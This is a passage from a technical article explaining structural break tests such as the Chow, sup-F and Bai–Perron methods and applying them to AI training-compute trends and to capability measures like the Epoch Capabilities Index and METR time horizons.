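# Structural break detection: testing whether AI and compute trends changed regime

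## How to test whether a trend has changed

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a time series. After a break, a quantity might grow faster, stay at a new level or fluctuate more widely. Economists developed many of the statistical tests for such breaks to study series like GDP and trade. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), for example, applies them to labour productivity in American manufacturing.

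The same tests apply to trends in artificial intelligence, such as the computing power used to train models, benchmark scores, and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Analysts have reported bends in several of these trends, which matter because most forecasts extend the latest slope. If growth really did speed up, a forecast based on the older slope will fall further behind every year, but if the bend was due to chance, a forecast based on the newer slope will overshoot by more each year. A statistical test can estimate how often a bend of that size would appear in a series whose trend had never changed, but it cannot identify the cause of a bend or guarantee that it will last.

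### Regimes, kinks and jumps

The usual starting point is a series whose mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation of each value with earlier ones) stay constant. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) counts a change in any of these as a structural break. A growing series has no constant mean, so the parameters that matter for a trend are the level of the trend line, its slope, and the variance of the points around it. A regime is a period in which these parameters stay the same, so a series with one break has two regimes.

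Kinks and jumps in a trend line look alike on a noisy chart but have very different consequences. A kink changes the slope and leaves the line connected, while a jump shifts the level, after which growth may continue at the old pace.

Before testing for a break, analysts put the data on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, anything that grows by a constant percentage curves upwards ever more steeply, so it always seems to have taken off recently. If y = A × 10^(bt), with t in years, then log10(y) = log10(A) + bt, which is a straight line with slope b. A bend in the line therefore means that the growth rate has changed. The log scale also treats errors in proportion, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a tiny early system as for a huge recent one. On an ordinary scale, the last few points would dominate the fit.

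The slope converts directly into a doubling time. Setting 10^(bt) equal to 2 and solving for t gives log10(2)/b years, or

months to double = 12 × log10(2) / b

A slope of b = 0.6 means growth of 0.6 powers of ten (about fourfold) per year, or a doubling every 6 months. A slope of 0.2 means a doubling every 18 months.

One equation holds both kinds of change:

log10 y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·D(t)·(t − T) + u(t)

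Here T is the date of the break, D(t) is 0 up to that date and 1 after it, and u(t) is the error, the distance of each point from the line. The coefficient c is the jump and d is the kink. Kejriwal and Perron use two versions in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, one with only a kink and one with both. The difference between a jump and a kink matters for forecasts. If a series doubles every 18 months and then jumps by c = 0.3, five years later it is twice as high as it would have been without the break. A kink of d = 0.4 instead shortens the doubling time to 6 months, and after five years the series is a hundred times as high as it would have been.

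### The Chow test

In *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, Chow (1960) began by asking whether additional observations belong to a regression that has already been fitted. The test can be applied to a trend with a suspected break at a known date.

1. Fit one straight line to all n points by least squares. Square the vertical distance of each point from the line and add up the squares. This is the residual sum of squares, RSS_pooled.
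2. Split the series at the date and fit a separate line to each side. This gives RSS_1 and RSS_2.
3. Compute

   F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_1 − RSS_2) / k] / [(RSS_1 + RSS_2) / (n − 2k)]

   where k is the number of coefficients in each line (two: a level and a slope).
4. Compare F with the critical value of the F-distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they could coincide with it. A better fit alone is therefore not evidence of a break, and the formula measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the remaining noise. If there is no break, the two should be about equal, so F should be near 1.

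Take an invented series of 20 points. One line leaves a residual sum of squares of 2.0, and two lines leave 1.3. Then

F = (0.7 / 2) / (1.3 / 16) = 4.31

Purdue University's *Critical Values of the F-Distribution* gives a 5% critical value of 3.634 for 2 and 16 degrees of freedom. The F statistic exceeds it, so the break is statistically significant at that level. The p-value is about 0.03, so a series with no break would produce an F at least this large about three times in a hundred.

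That number depends on three assumptions: the analyst chose the date without looking at the series, the errors are independent of one another, and the errors have the same variance on both sides of the date. In a sample this small, it also depends on the errors being normally distributed. For AI trends, the first three assumptions are all questionable, most often the one about the date.

A large F in the Chow test can come from a jump in level, a change in slope or both, because the two fitted lines don't have to meet at the break date. A one-off jump can therefore produce a large F even if the growth rate stays the same. Someone who wants to claim faster growth should look at the slopes separately, or fit two lines that meet at the break date, which adds one extra coefficient instead of two.

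### When the analyst searches for the date

Analysts almost always choose which date to test by looking at a chart and noticing a bend. This is a search over many dates, even if the software runs only one test. In 20 points of random noise around a straight line, some date will split the series better than the others, and the bend the analyst notices is likely to be near it.

Quandt proposed in 1960 to make the search explicit: compute the test statistic at every admissible date and keep the largest. In regression form this is the sup-F test, also known as the Quandt–Andrews or QLR test. The statistic was easy to compute, but nobody knew what values to expect from it when there was no break. The difficulty, as Mikusheva (2007), in *Breaks and Cointegration*, explains, is that the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break, and standard theory does not cover that situation.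 Andrews worked out the distribution in 1993. In large samples without a break, the largest F behaves like

the maximum over τ of B(τ)′B(τ) / [k·τ·(1 − τ)]

where τ is the candidate date as a fraction of the series and B is a set of k independent Brownian bridges, random paths that start and end at zero. No formula for the critical values drops out of this, but a computer can simulate the paths and read the values off.

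The denominator τ(1 − τ) goes to zero at both ends of the series, where one of the two lines has very few points to fit. If the break is placed two points before the end, for example, the second line fits its two points perfectly whether or not the trend changed. Analysts therefore trim the search, commonly by 15% at each end, and look for breaks only in the middle 70%. With that trimming, the test can't test for a break in the last 15% of a series, which tends to be the period of interest for AI trends.

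How much the search costs is visible in the corrected tables of Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. They list values in chi-square form; as Cottrell (2011) explained to a puzzled user of the statistics package gretl, dividing by the number of coefficients under test converts them to the F form. For two coefficients at the 5% level:

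| Part of the series searched | Andrews's value | In F form |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 5.97 | 2.99 |
| Middle 40% | 10.34 | 5.17 |
| Middle 70% | 11.72 | 5.86 |
| Middle 80% | 12.17 | 6.09 |
| Middle 90% | 12.80 | 6.40 |

The first row is for a break date fixed in advance, so its critical value is the ordinary large-sample one. The critical values in the rows below it are higher because those tests search over many possible break dates.

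In the invented series, the F statistic of 4.31 is not significant when the break date is searched for. It is below the 5% critical value of 5.86 and even the 10% value of 5.00. Fitting two lines reduced the residual sum of squares from 2.0 to 1.3. That was enough for a date fixed in advance, which required a reduction to about 1.38, but a searched date requires about 1.15. The data are the same in both tests, so the result changes only because of how the analyst chose the date. An analyst who searches for the date but still uses the critical value of 3.63 will find breaks in unbroken series at more than twice the nominal 5% rate.

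An analyst can set the break date in advance by taking it from an outside event, provided they did not pick the event after seeing the bend. Alternatively, one person can propose a date from the data available at the time, and others can test whether the new slope holds on data that arrived afterwards.

For an example with plenty of data, the textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* regresses American GDP growth on its own past values and on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, using quarterly figures from 1962 to 2012. Testing for a break at each date in the central 70% of the sample gives a largest F-statistic of 6.65, at the last quarter of 1980. This exceeds the 1% critical value of 6.02 for the three coefficients tested, so the evidence for a break is strong. But according to the chapter, the test also tends to reject stability when the coefficients drift slowly. A significant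 result is therefore stronger evidence against one constant trend than it is for a sudden change on a particular date.

More data do not remove the error in the estimated date of a break. Casini and Perron (2018) note in their review, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, that as a series gets longer, the break's estimated position as a fraction of the series converges on the true value, but its estimated date does not. For small breaks, the standard confidence intervals are too narrow, and one method with more accurate coverage can return an interval as long as the entire sample.

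### Why a line against time needs its own critical values

The value of 5.86 also depends on a condition that trend charts violate. Andrews's distribution assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample. That may be roughly true in a regression of GDP growth on interest rates, but in a regression on time the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases.

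*Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the theory to trending variables, and *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) tabulated critical values for a linear trend. For one break in both level and slope, with a search over the middle 90% of the sample, Kurozumi's 5% critical value is 13.70, compared with Andrews's 12.80 (6.85 and 6.40 in F form). Allowing for a trend therefore raises the critical value further, though by much less than searching for the break date does.

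For a short series, simulating the critical value is often better. The analyst treats the single fitted line and its estimated noise as the truth, generates several thousand artificial series at the same dates as the real observations, runs the whole search on each, and records the largest F. The 95th percentile of those maxima is the 5% critical value. This accounts for the trend, the small sample (Andrews's and Kurozumi's values are both large-sample approximations), and the uneven spacing that is normal when the observations are model releases. It works only if the artificial noise resembles the real noise, which depends on the other two assumptions.

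### Noise that looks like a break

Errors around a trend tend to come in runs. A developer that is ahead of the trend in January is probably still ahead in July, because the next model reuses most of the methods and hardware of the last. Statisticians call this serial correlation, and the simplest model of it is

u(t) = α·u(t − 1) + e(t)

where e(t) is a fresh, independent shock and α is the share of each error that carries over to the next period. With α = 0 the errors are independent, as the Chow test assumes.

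Suppose instead that α = 0.5 and that the last few errors happen to be high. A line fitted to that stretch comes out steeper or higher, and the Chow formula counts each of those points as independent evidence of a break. In a long series, the ordinary formula understates the variance of a fitted slope by a factor of about (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 3 when α is 0.5. Dividing the invented example's 4.31 by 3 gives about 1.4, which is unremarkable even for a break date fixed in advance. The example has only twenty points, so this correction is rough, but the effect is large.

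At α = 1 the series has a unit root, which means that each shock moves it permanently and it has no fixed trend line to return to. Such a series wanders, and stretches of it look very much like separate trends. Mikusheva shows how unreliable ordinary regression is for these series, using two unrelated random walks. When an analyst regresses one on the other, the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample lengthens, so in large samples the analyst almost always finds a relationship where there is none. The same problem arises when the analyst fits one or two straight lines against time to a random walk.

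A break can also be mistaken for a unit root. Both a break and a shock to a unit-root series move the series permanently, so a standard unit-root test that ignores a break will tend to find a unit root even when there is none. Perron made this point in 1989 with the main American macroeconomic series, which most economists then thought had unit roots. Once Perron allowed for a break at the Great Depression in 1929 and another at the oil shock of 1973, the tests rejected a unit root in most of the series. Christiano, and Zivot and Andrews, replied in 1992 that Perron had treated the two dates as known, although anybody who had seen the data would choose them. Mikusheva recounts that most of the rejections disappeared when the critical values allowed for a search over break dates, even though the test statistics were unchanged.

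Unequal variance is the least known of the three problems. The denominator of the Chow statistic pools the noise from both regimes into one estimate. If a long early stretch is quiet and a short late one is noisy, that estimate is too low for the late stretch, where the slope is uncertain, and the test flags random tilts there as breaks. If the long stretch is noisy and the short one is quiet, the test misses real breaks. Casini and Perron report that a change in variance can distort the tests severely. Such a change is also a structural break, though not the kind most people are looking for.

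### Remedies, and what a short series does to them

The standard way to correct for serial correlation and unequal variance is to keep the fitted lines but replace the test's variance estimate with a robust one, which can treat each regime separately. This requires estimating how strongly errors correlate at each distance in time, which is possible with a few hundred quarters of data but hardly with twenty model releases. Casini and Perron warn that even the corrected tests reject too often when serial correlation is strong. They suggest the bootstrap as a possible solution. It simulates critical values as above, but with artificial errors that carry over from one period to the next like the real ones. However, the bootstrap relies on an estimate of α, and the least-squares estimate can be much too low when α is close to 1.

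Some versions of the test can also miss a large break because they estimate the noise from the single-line fit, which assumes that no break exists. When the break is large, the single line is far from the data for long stretches, and the test counts those misses as strong, persistent noise. In simulations by Vogelsang that Casini and Perron describe, the power of one such test could fall towards zero as the break got larger. Casini and Perron recommend versions that estimate the noise after fitting the break.

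If a series has a unit root, the right approach is to analyse the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels, which turns a kink in the trend into a shift in the average change. Kejriwal and Perron note that tests on the differenced data perform very poorly if the series has no unit root. This is because the average change over a stretch is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the observations in between don't affect the estimated growth rate.

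This leaves what Kejriwal and Perron call a circular testing problem. The analyst has to know whether there is a unit root to choose the right break test, and has to know whether there is a break to test for a unit root. Perron and Yabu's 2009 test is the best-known solution. At each candidate date, the analyst fits the broken trend, estimates α from the residuals with a correction for the downward bias, and sets α to exactly 1 if the estimate is close to 1. The analyst then subtracts α times the previous value from each value, tests for the break in the transformed series, and combines the results from all dates into one weighted average. The critical values hardly depend on whether there is a unit root, so the analyst can test for a break without settling that question first. In Kejriwal and Perron's extension to several breaks, the 5% critical value for deciding between one kink and two,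 with 15% trimming, is 2.19 if shocks fade and 2.22 if they never do, and the analyst uses the larger value.

With 20 points, though, an autoregressive coefficient well below 1 can count as "close to 1". If the cut-off is 1/√n below 1, it is about 0.78 at n = 20, so the test would treat a series whose shocks shrink by a fifth each period as one whose shocks last forever. This makes false breaks less likely but real ones harder to detect. The test can easily miss a moderate change in slope, which is what most claims about AI trends amount to, so failing to find a break is poor evidence that a trend has stayed the same.

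Adding more breaks to the model makes all of this harder because each regime then has fewer data points. Procedures for several breaks exist, most notably the Bai–Perron method, but Mikusheva tells students that anyone who needs multiple breaks in a relatively small sample should probably use a different kind of model, such as one with coefficients that change continuously.

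## Breaks in the growth of training compute since 1950

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. In 2018, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the training compute of the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The total increase was 300,000-fold, based on around 15 data points, according to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2019, an OpenAI addendum added ten older papers and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Together these results amounted to a claim of a structural break in 2012, based on about 25 systems.

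The 3.4-month doubling trend did not last. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the language model with the most training compute in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. At the old pace, training compute would have grown several hundredfold over that period.

### Three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses far more data, covering 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952. Each system had to involve learning, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of four other criteria, which were more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important technical advance and deployment in a notable product. The researchers used their own judgement to select systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations.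 If a paper did not give its training compute, they estimated it by counting the model's operations or from the processors and hours used. They left out five systems with unusually low compute.

They divided the rest into three eras:

| Era | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
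| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The doubling time before 2010 is close to that of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the boundaries between these eras and did not test them. They dated deep learning to 2010 because by then researchers were commonly training large models on graphics processors (GPUs), some deep networks were highly competitive, and speech recognition was turning to deep learning. The more usual date is 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet appeared. Using 2012 instead changes the results only slightly, moving the doubling time for all models after the boundary from 5.6 to 5.7 months and the one before it from 21.3 to 19.6 months. The slopes are therefore much better established than the date of the boundary, and the researchers saw no jump that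 would help to date it.

A rough test using the published intervals suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for the change in slope. In powers of ten per year, the slopes are 0.17 before 2010 and 0.63 after, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.11. The difference is about four standard errors. Its square, about 16, exceeds 11.72, the critical value in Andrews's table for two coefficients and a searched date. Dividing by 3 for serial correlation, as in the earlier example, would leave about 5.5. That is too low for a searched date but above 3.84, the critical value for a single coefficient at a date fixed in advance. AlexNet was famous before anyone plotted training compute, which supports treating the date as fixed. Another table in the paper gives nearly the same regular-scale models an interval of only 5.1 to 6.2 months, which would make the difference about twelve standard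 errors.

### The Bai–Perron method

Someone who claims three eras needs a test that can handle several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard one in 1998. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates at which separate lines leave the smallest total residual sum of squares:

1. Set a minimum segment length, often 15% of the observations.
2. Fit a line to every admissible run of consecutive observations and store its RSS. For 121 models there are at most 7,381 runs.
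3. Build up the best partition one break at a time:

   best(m, t) = the minimum over s of [best(m − 1, s) + RSS(s + 1, t)]

Here best(m, t) is the lowest total for the first t observations with m breaks, and s is the last observation before the final break.

Step 3 is dynamic programming. Wherever the last break falls, the observations before it must themselves be divided in the best possible way, so the computer can reuse the stored results. Trying every set of five breaks among 121 models would require comparing about 190 million partitions.

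To choose the number of breaks, the analyst starts with none and runs a sup-F test. After accepting some breaks, the analyst runs the same test within each segment and keeps the largest statistic. The critical value rises with the number of segments, and the procedure stops when the largest statistic falls below it. The procedure can stop too early if growth speeds up and later slows down, because a single break may fit such a series little better than no break. Bai and Perron therefore recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against an unspecified number of breaks, up to some maximum.

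The method also gives a confidence interval for each break date. In the simplest case, a jump in level with independent errors, the 95% interval extends about 11 × σ²/c² observations to either side, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c is the size of the jump. That is about 11 observations each way for a jump of one standard deviation, and about three for a jump of two.

The minimum segment length limits which breaks the method can find in the compute data. Each segment must contain at least 15 per cent of the 121 models, or 18, and only 19 models predate 2010. A break in 2010 would therefore be at the edge of the search range, and one in 1990 would be outside it. If the minimum were set in years instead, each segment would have to span at least ten and a half years, which would allow a break in 2010 but not in 2015. Like the Chow test, Bai and Perron's algorithm also allows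 the trend line to jump at every break. Fitting lines that have to meet requires a different algorithm, because moving one line also moves its neighbours.

### Changepoint detection with a penalty

Changepoint algorithms usually replace the sequence of tests with a price for each break. The best known is PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published in 2012. It minimises

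the sum over segments of C(segment) + β × (number of breaks)

where C is the cost of fitting a segment and β is the penalty. For a straight line with normal errors of known variance σ², the cost is RSS/σ². An extra break is worthwhile only if it lowers the total cost by more than β.

A common penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against complexity by adding ln(n) for each parameter. A break adds three parameters (a level, a slope and a date), so with 121 models β is 3 × ln(121), or 14.4. This is somewhat stricter than Andrews's 11.72.

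PELT goes through the series in order and records the lowest cost of dividing the observations so far. It stops considering an earlier date for the latest break once the lowest cost up to that date, plus the cost of the segment since, exceeds the lowest cost up to the current observation. Such a date can never become the best choice later. This pruning saves a lot of time on series with tens of thousands of points, but a full search is quick anyway for 121 models.

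PELT returns a set of dates without p-values or confidence intervals, so an analyst should check whether the same dates appear under a different penalty. Serial correlation makes PELT split the series too often, just as it inflates the F-statistic. If the analyst allows very short segments, PELT may also treat one or two extreme systems as a separate regime.

### Two trends at the same time

Both methods order the models by publication date and split the sequence at certain dates. Sevilla and colleagues' regular-scale and large-scale models, however, coexist from 2015 to 2022, so a date cannot separate them. The data are therefore a mixture of two trends, which a break test can wrongly identify as a change over time.

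Suppose that from late 2015 a fifth of new models use 100 times as much compute as the rest, and that neither group's growth rate changes. The average of log10 compute then rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which looks like a 2.5-fold jump. If the share of large models instead climbs from zero to a fifth over two years, the average grows by an extra 0.2 per year during that time, which looks like a kink. The scatter around the trend line also increases. A break test would correctly detect a change in the average, but a forecast that extended the steeper slope would be too high, because the extra growth ends when the share stops rising.

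Something similar may have happened to *AI and Compute*. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over roughly the same period, from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. From then until 2022 it was 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period was 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the fitted level drops between them. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth of that. Developers are unlikely to have cut their training runs that much so suddenly. Removing large-scale models shrinks the drop to about fivefold, so mixing them with other models explains much of it, but not all.

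Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017. They preferred two trends because these better predicted what happened after 2017 and because companies had begun to spend far more on flagship projects, but they said they were not confident in the distinction.

Their method of separating the groups does little to show that the large-scale models are a distinct population. They first picked out these models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule selects models whose log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 changes the large-scale doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But a threshold will produce an upper group even if there is only one population. In a normal distribution, 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard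 deviations above the mean, and in the data from 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 models (24%) did. At a threshold of 0.54, the expected share is 29% and the observed share is 39%, which is a somewhat larger excess but still weak evidence for a separate group.

A proper test would fit two lines at once, estimate each model's probability of belonging to each line, and compare the fit with that of a single line. Like the sup-F test, it would need simulated critical values, because the second line's parameters are undefined if there is only one trend.

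### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, using 333 compute estimates for AI models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier paper. Unlike the earlier paper, it compared fits with and without a break. The analysts fitted a single exponential, a kink, and a break that allowed both a jump and a change of slope. They chose the break date with the lowest BIC and required at least ten AI models on either side.

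For notable models as a whole, the analysts found growth of 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), or a doubling every 5.9 months, and no convincing break. An ordinary chi-squared test for a kink towards faster growth gave a p-value of 0.011, which would normally count as significant, but the test does not correct for the search over dates. The BIC was also 6 points worse with the kink than without it. When the analysts resampled the data, the date of the kink ranged from November 2013 to October 2023, and the growth rate after it ranged from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. Extremely high rates can arise when a break falls near the end of the series.

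The result was different for frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. Their growth slowed around 2018. How much it slowed depends on whether the analyst includes two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and allows a jump:

| AlphaGo systems | Type of break | BIC (lower is better) | Date and interval | Growth afterwards, per year |
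|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | None | 222.4 | – | 5.3× |
| Excluded | Kink | 201.5 | January 2018 (October 2016–August 2019) | 4.2× |
| Excluded | Jump and kink | 203.2 | August 2018 (September 2014–June 2020) | 4.8× |
| Included | None | 239.3 | – | 5.3× |
| Included | Kink | 201.4 | January 2018 (December 2016–January 2018) | 3.3× |
| Included | Jump and kink | 195.1 | June 2018 (December 2016–April 2019) | 4.4× |

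BIC scores are comparable only between fits to the same set of AI models. Without the AlphaGo systems, a kink and a jump fit the data almost equally well. With them, the version with a jump fits best, although Epoch AI highlights the growth rate of 3.3 times a year estimated from the version with a kink. The estimated growth rates after a break range from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, and forecasts based on those two rates differ by a factor of about six after five years.

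Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo systems from its preferred fit because, unusually, most of their training compute went into simulating games. The argument is reasonable, but the analysts made it knowing how the two systems affected the trend. They warned that neither the date of the break nor the growth rates were robust.

The evidence that growth slowed is stronger than the evidence for how much it slowed. A fit with a break beat the single exponential in every resampled dataset, with or without the AlphaGo systems. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few models, but this is not a significance test, because resampling a series with a bend reproduces the bend. Resampling also treats the models as independent. In a running top ten they aren't, because each new entrant raises the compute threshold for the next and a handful of developers supply many of the models.

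Later models provide another check. Frontier compute grew 6.9 times a year between 2010 and June 2020. Extending that trend from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) to December 2023 gives more than five times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra. The 2022 paper's large-scale trend of 2.3 times a year gives about a ninth of that estimate. Growth of 4 times a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI already had the data on Gemini Ultra, so this is not a real forecast. The other two rates come from earlier data, and their forecasts were far off.

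In both analyses, a few very large projects began using far more compute than the rest after 2015, and compute at the frontier then grew more slowly. The three-era account treats these projects as a new group of models with its own slow trend, while Epoch AI's later account describes a single frontier whose growth rate changed once. The later account does not require picking out a group of models by hand, and it fits the models of 2023 much better. Epoch AI suggested that developers could scale up quickly at first because their experiments were small relative to the available hardware, and that growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters, but it had little confidence in this explanation.

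Language models show how a catch-up can look like a new growth regime. The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024. But they started far below the largest systems in other fields, and once they caught up around mid-2020, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to a factor of about 5 a year.

### Growth since 2020

That rate appears to have held. On its trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. For AI models in general, it estimates 4.4 times a year since 2010. Each estimate is a single slope, so it doesn't test for a recent break, but a large break would probably have moved the estimates away from the 2024 results.

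A break may still lie ahead. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If training runs keep growing by a factor of 5 a year, the share of new chips needed for the largest runs will double each year, which cannot continue for long.

Knowing that a trend must end is not enough to predict when. In a 2022 projection, Epoch AI assumed that compute growth would eventually return to the pace of Moore's law, most likely after about eight years. Its median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, with an upper bound of 10^26.1. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the upper bound.

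### Errors in the compute estimates

Figures like the one for Grok 4 are uncertain because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), then lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov also noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

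The effect of such errors on a break test depends on how they vary over time. Random errors of constant size make real breaks harder to find but don't create false ones. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for these errors by multiplying each estimate by a random factor between a half and two when they calculated their intervals. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same.

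Errors that start or grow partway through the series are more harmful. If analysts have overestimated compute threefold ever since companies stopped publishing it, the series contains a false jump of log10(3), or 0.48. If the overestimate instead grows from nothing to threefold over three years, it adds 0.16 to the slope, and true growth of 4 times a year looks like 5.8. The same error could hide a real slowdown. Neither a larger sample nor a bootstrap that treats the errors as independent would help, because analysts tend to apply the same assumptions to many models. In 2022, for example, Epoch AI often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of their capacity. If actual utilisation rose over the years, the error in estimates based on that assumption would have grown.

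A change in what counts as training compute can have the same effect. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and many then learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew 4 to 5 times a year. It also estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 model probably used less than a tenth of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o. Starting from a tenth, reasoning training would match pretraining within about half a year at these rates, and total compute would then be about twice pretraining compute. An analyst who counts both stages could therefore find a speed-up that is absent from pretraining alone.

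## Did AI capabilities speed up in 2024?

Training compute measures what developers put into a model. It is harder to measure whether models began to improve faster, because ability has no natural unit. Single benchmarks are little help over several years, since models often go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it within a year or two. Two measures cover a longer period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, and both trends seem to steepen in 2024.

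### Two measures of capability

The ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical model behind it, using 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. Analysts fit C, D and α to all the scores at once, so they can compare models that never took the same test. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume a trend over time. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

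METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures AI capabilities by how long tasks take humans. It had software engineers attempt a set of tasks and recorded how long successful attempts took. The version of the set that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed has 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had to rely on an expert's estimate of the time. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Analysts plot the logarithm of the time horizon.

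### How segmented regression dates a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies segmented regression to the ECI. It uses the break equation from the first section with a kink but no jump, so the two lines meet at the break date T. With T fixed, the model is an ordinary regression, so Epoch AI fit it at each of 5,000 dates in the middle 80% of the period and kept the date with the smallest residual sum of squares.

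The analysis used a frontier series, which kept 17 of the 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The intervals come from resampling the data with replacement and repeating the procedure.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points per year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break, points per year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
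| Break date | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The growth rate before the break is the least certain part of the ECI result. Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before April 2024, and four of those were released within four months of each other around the start of 2022. The other two are GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024). The early scores are also imprecise because few benchmarks from that time are still in use. DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, has a range of 82 to 110 points.

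### Does the bend justify its extra parameters?

To check whether the better fit of the bent line was worth its extra parameters, Epoch AI used the BIC. For a least-squares fit,

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of points and k the number of parameters. The bend adds two parameters, a change of slope and a date, which cost 2 × ln(17), or 5.7 points. It lowers the first term by about 9.1, because the residual sum of squares falls by about 41%. The BIC therefore drops from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch AI converts into odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend.

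That is moderate evidence. The BIC penalizes the break date like any other parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date chosen by search. The same fall in the residual sum of squares gives an F-statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. The critical value is 3.84 for a date fixed in advance in a large sample, and 12.17 in Andrews's table for two coefficients and a search over the middle 80% of the sample. The right value for a single change in slope at a searched date, with 17 data points, probably lies between these and would have to come from a simulation. Serial correlation would weaken the result further. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, whereas a model with a break did better every time in its study of frontier compute.

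Prediction is a tougher test, since a model that has merely fitted noise should do badly on new data. Ho and colleagues projected frontier capabilities from the trend as of the start of September 2024, and the projection slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose that date because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This made it about the hardest date from which to extend the old trend.

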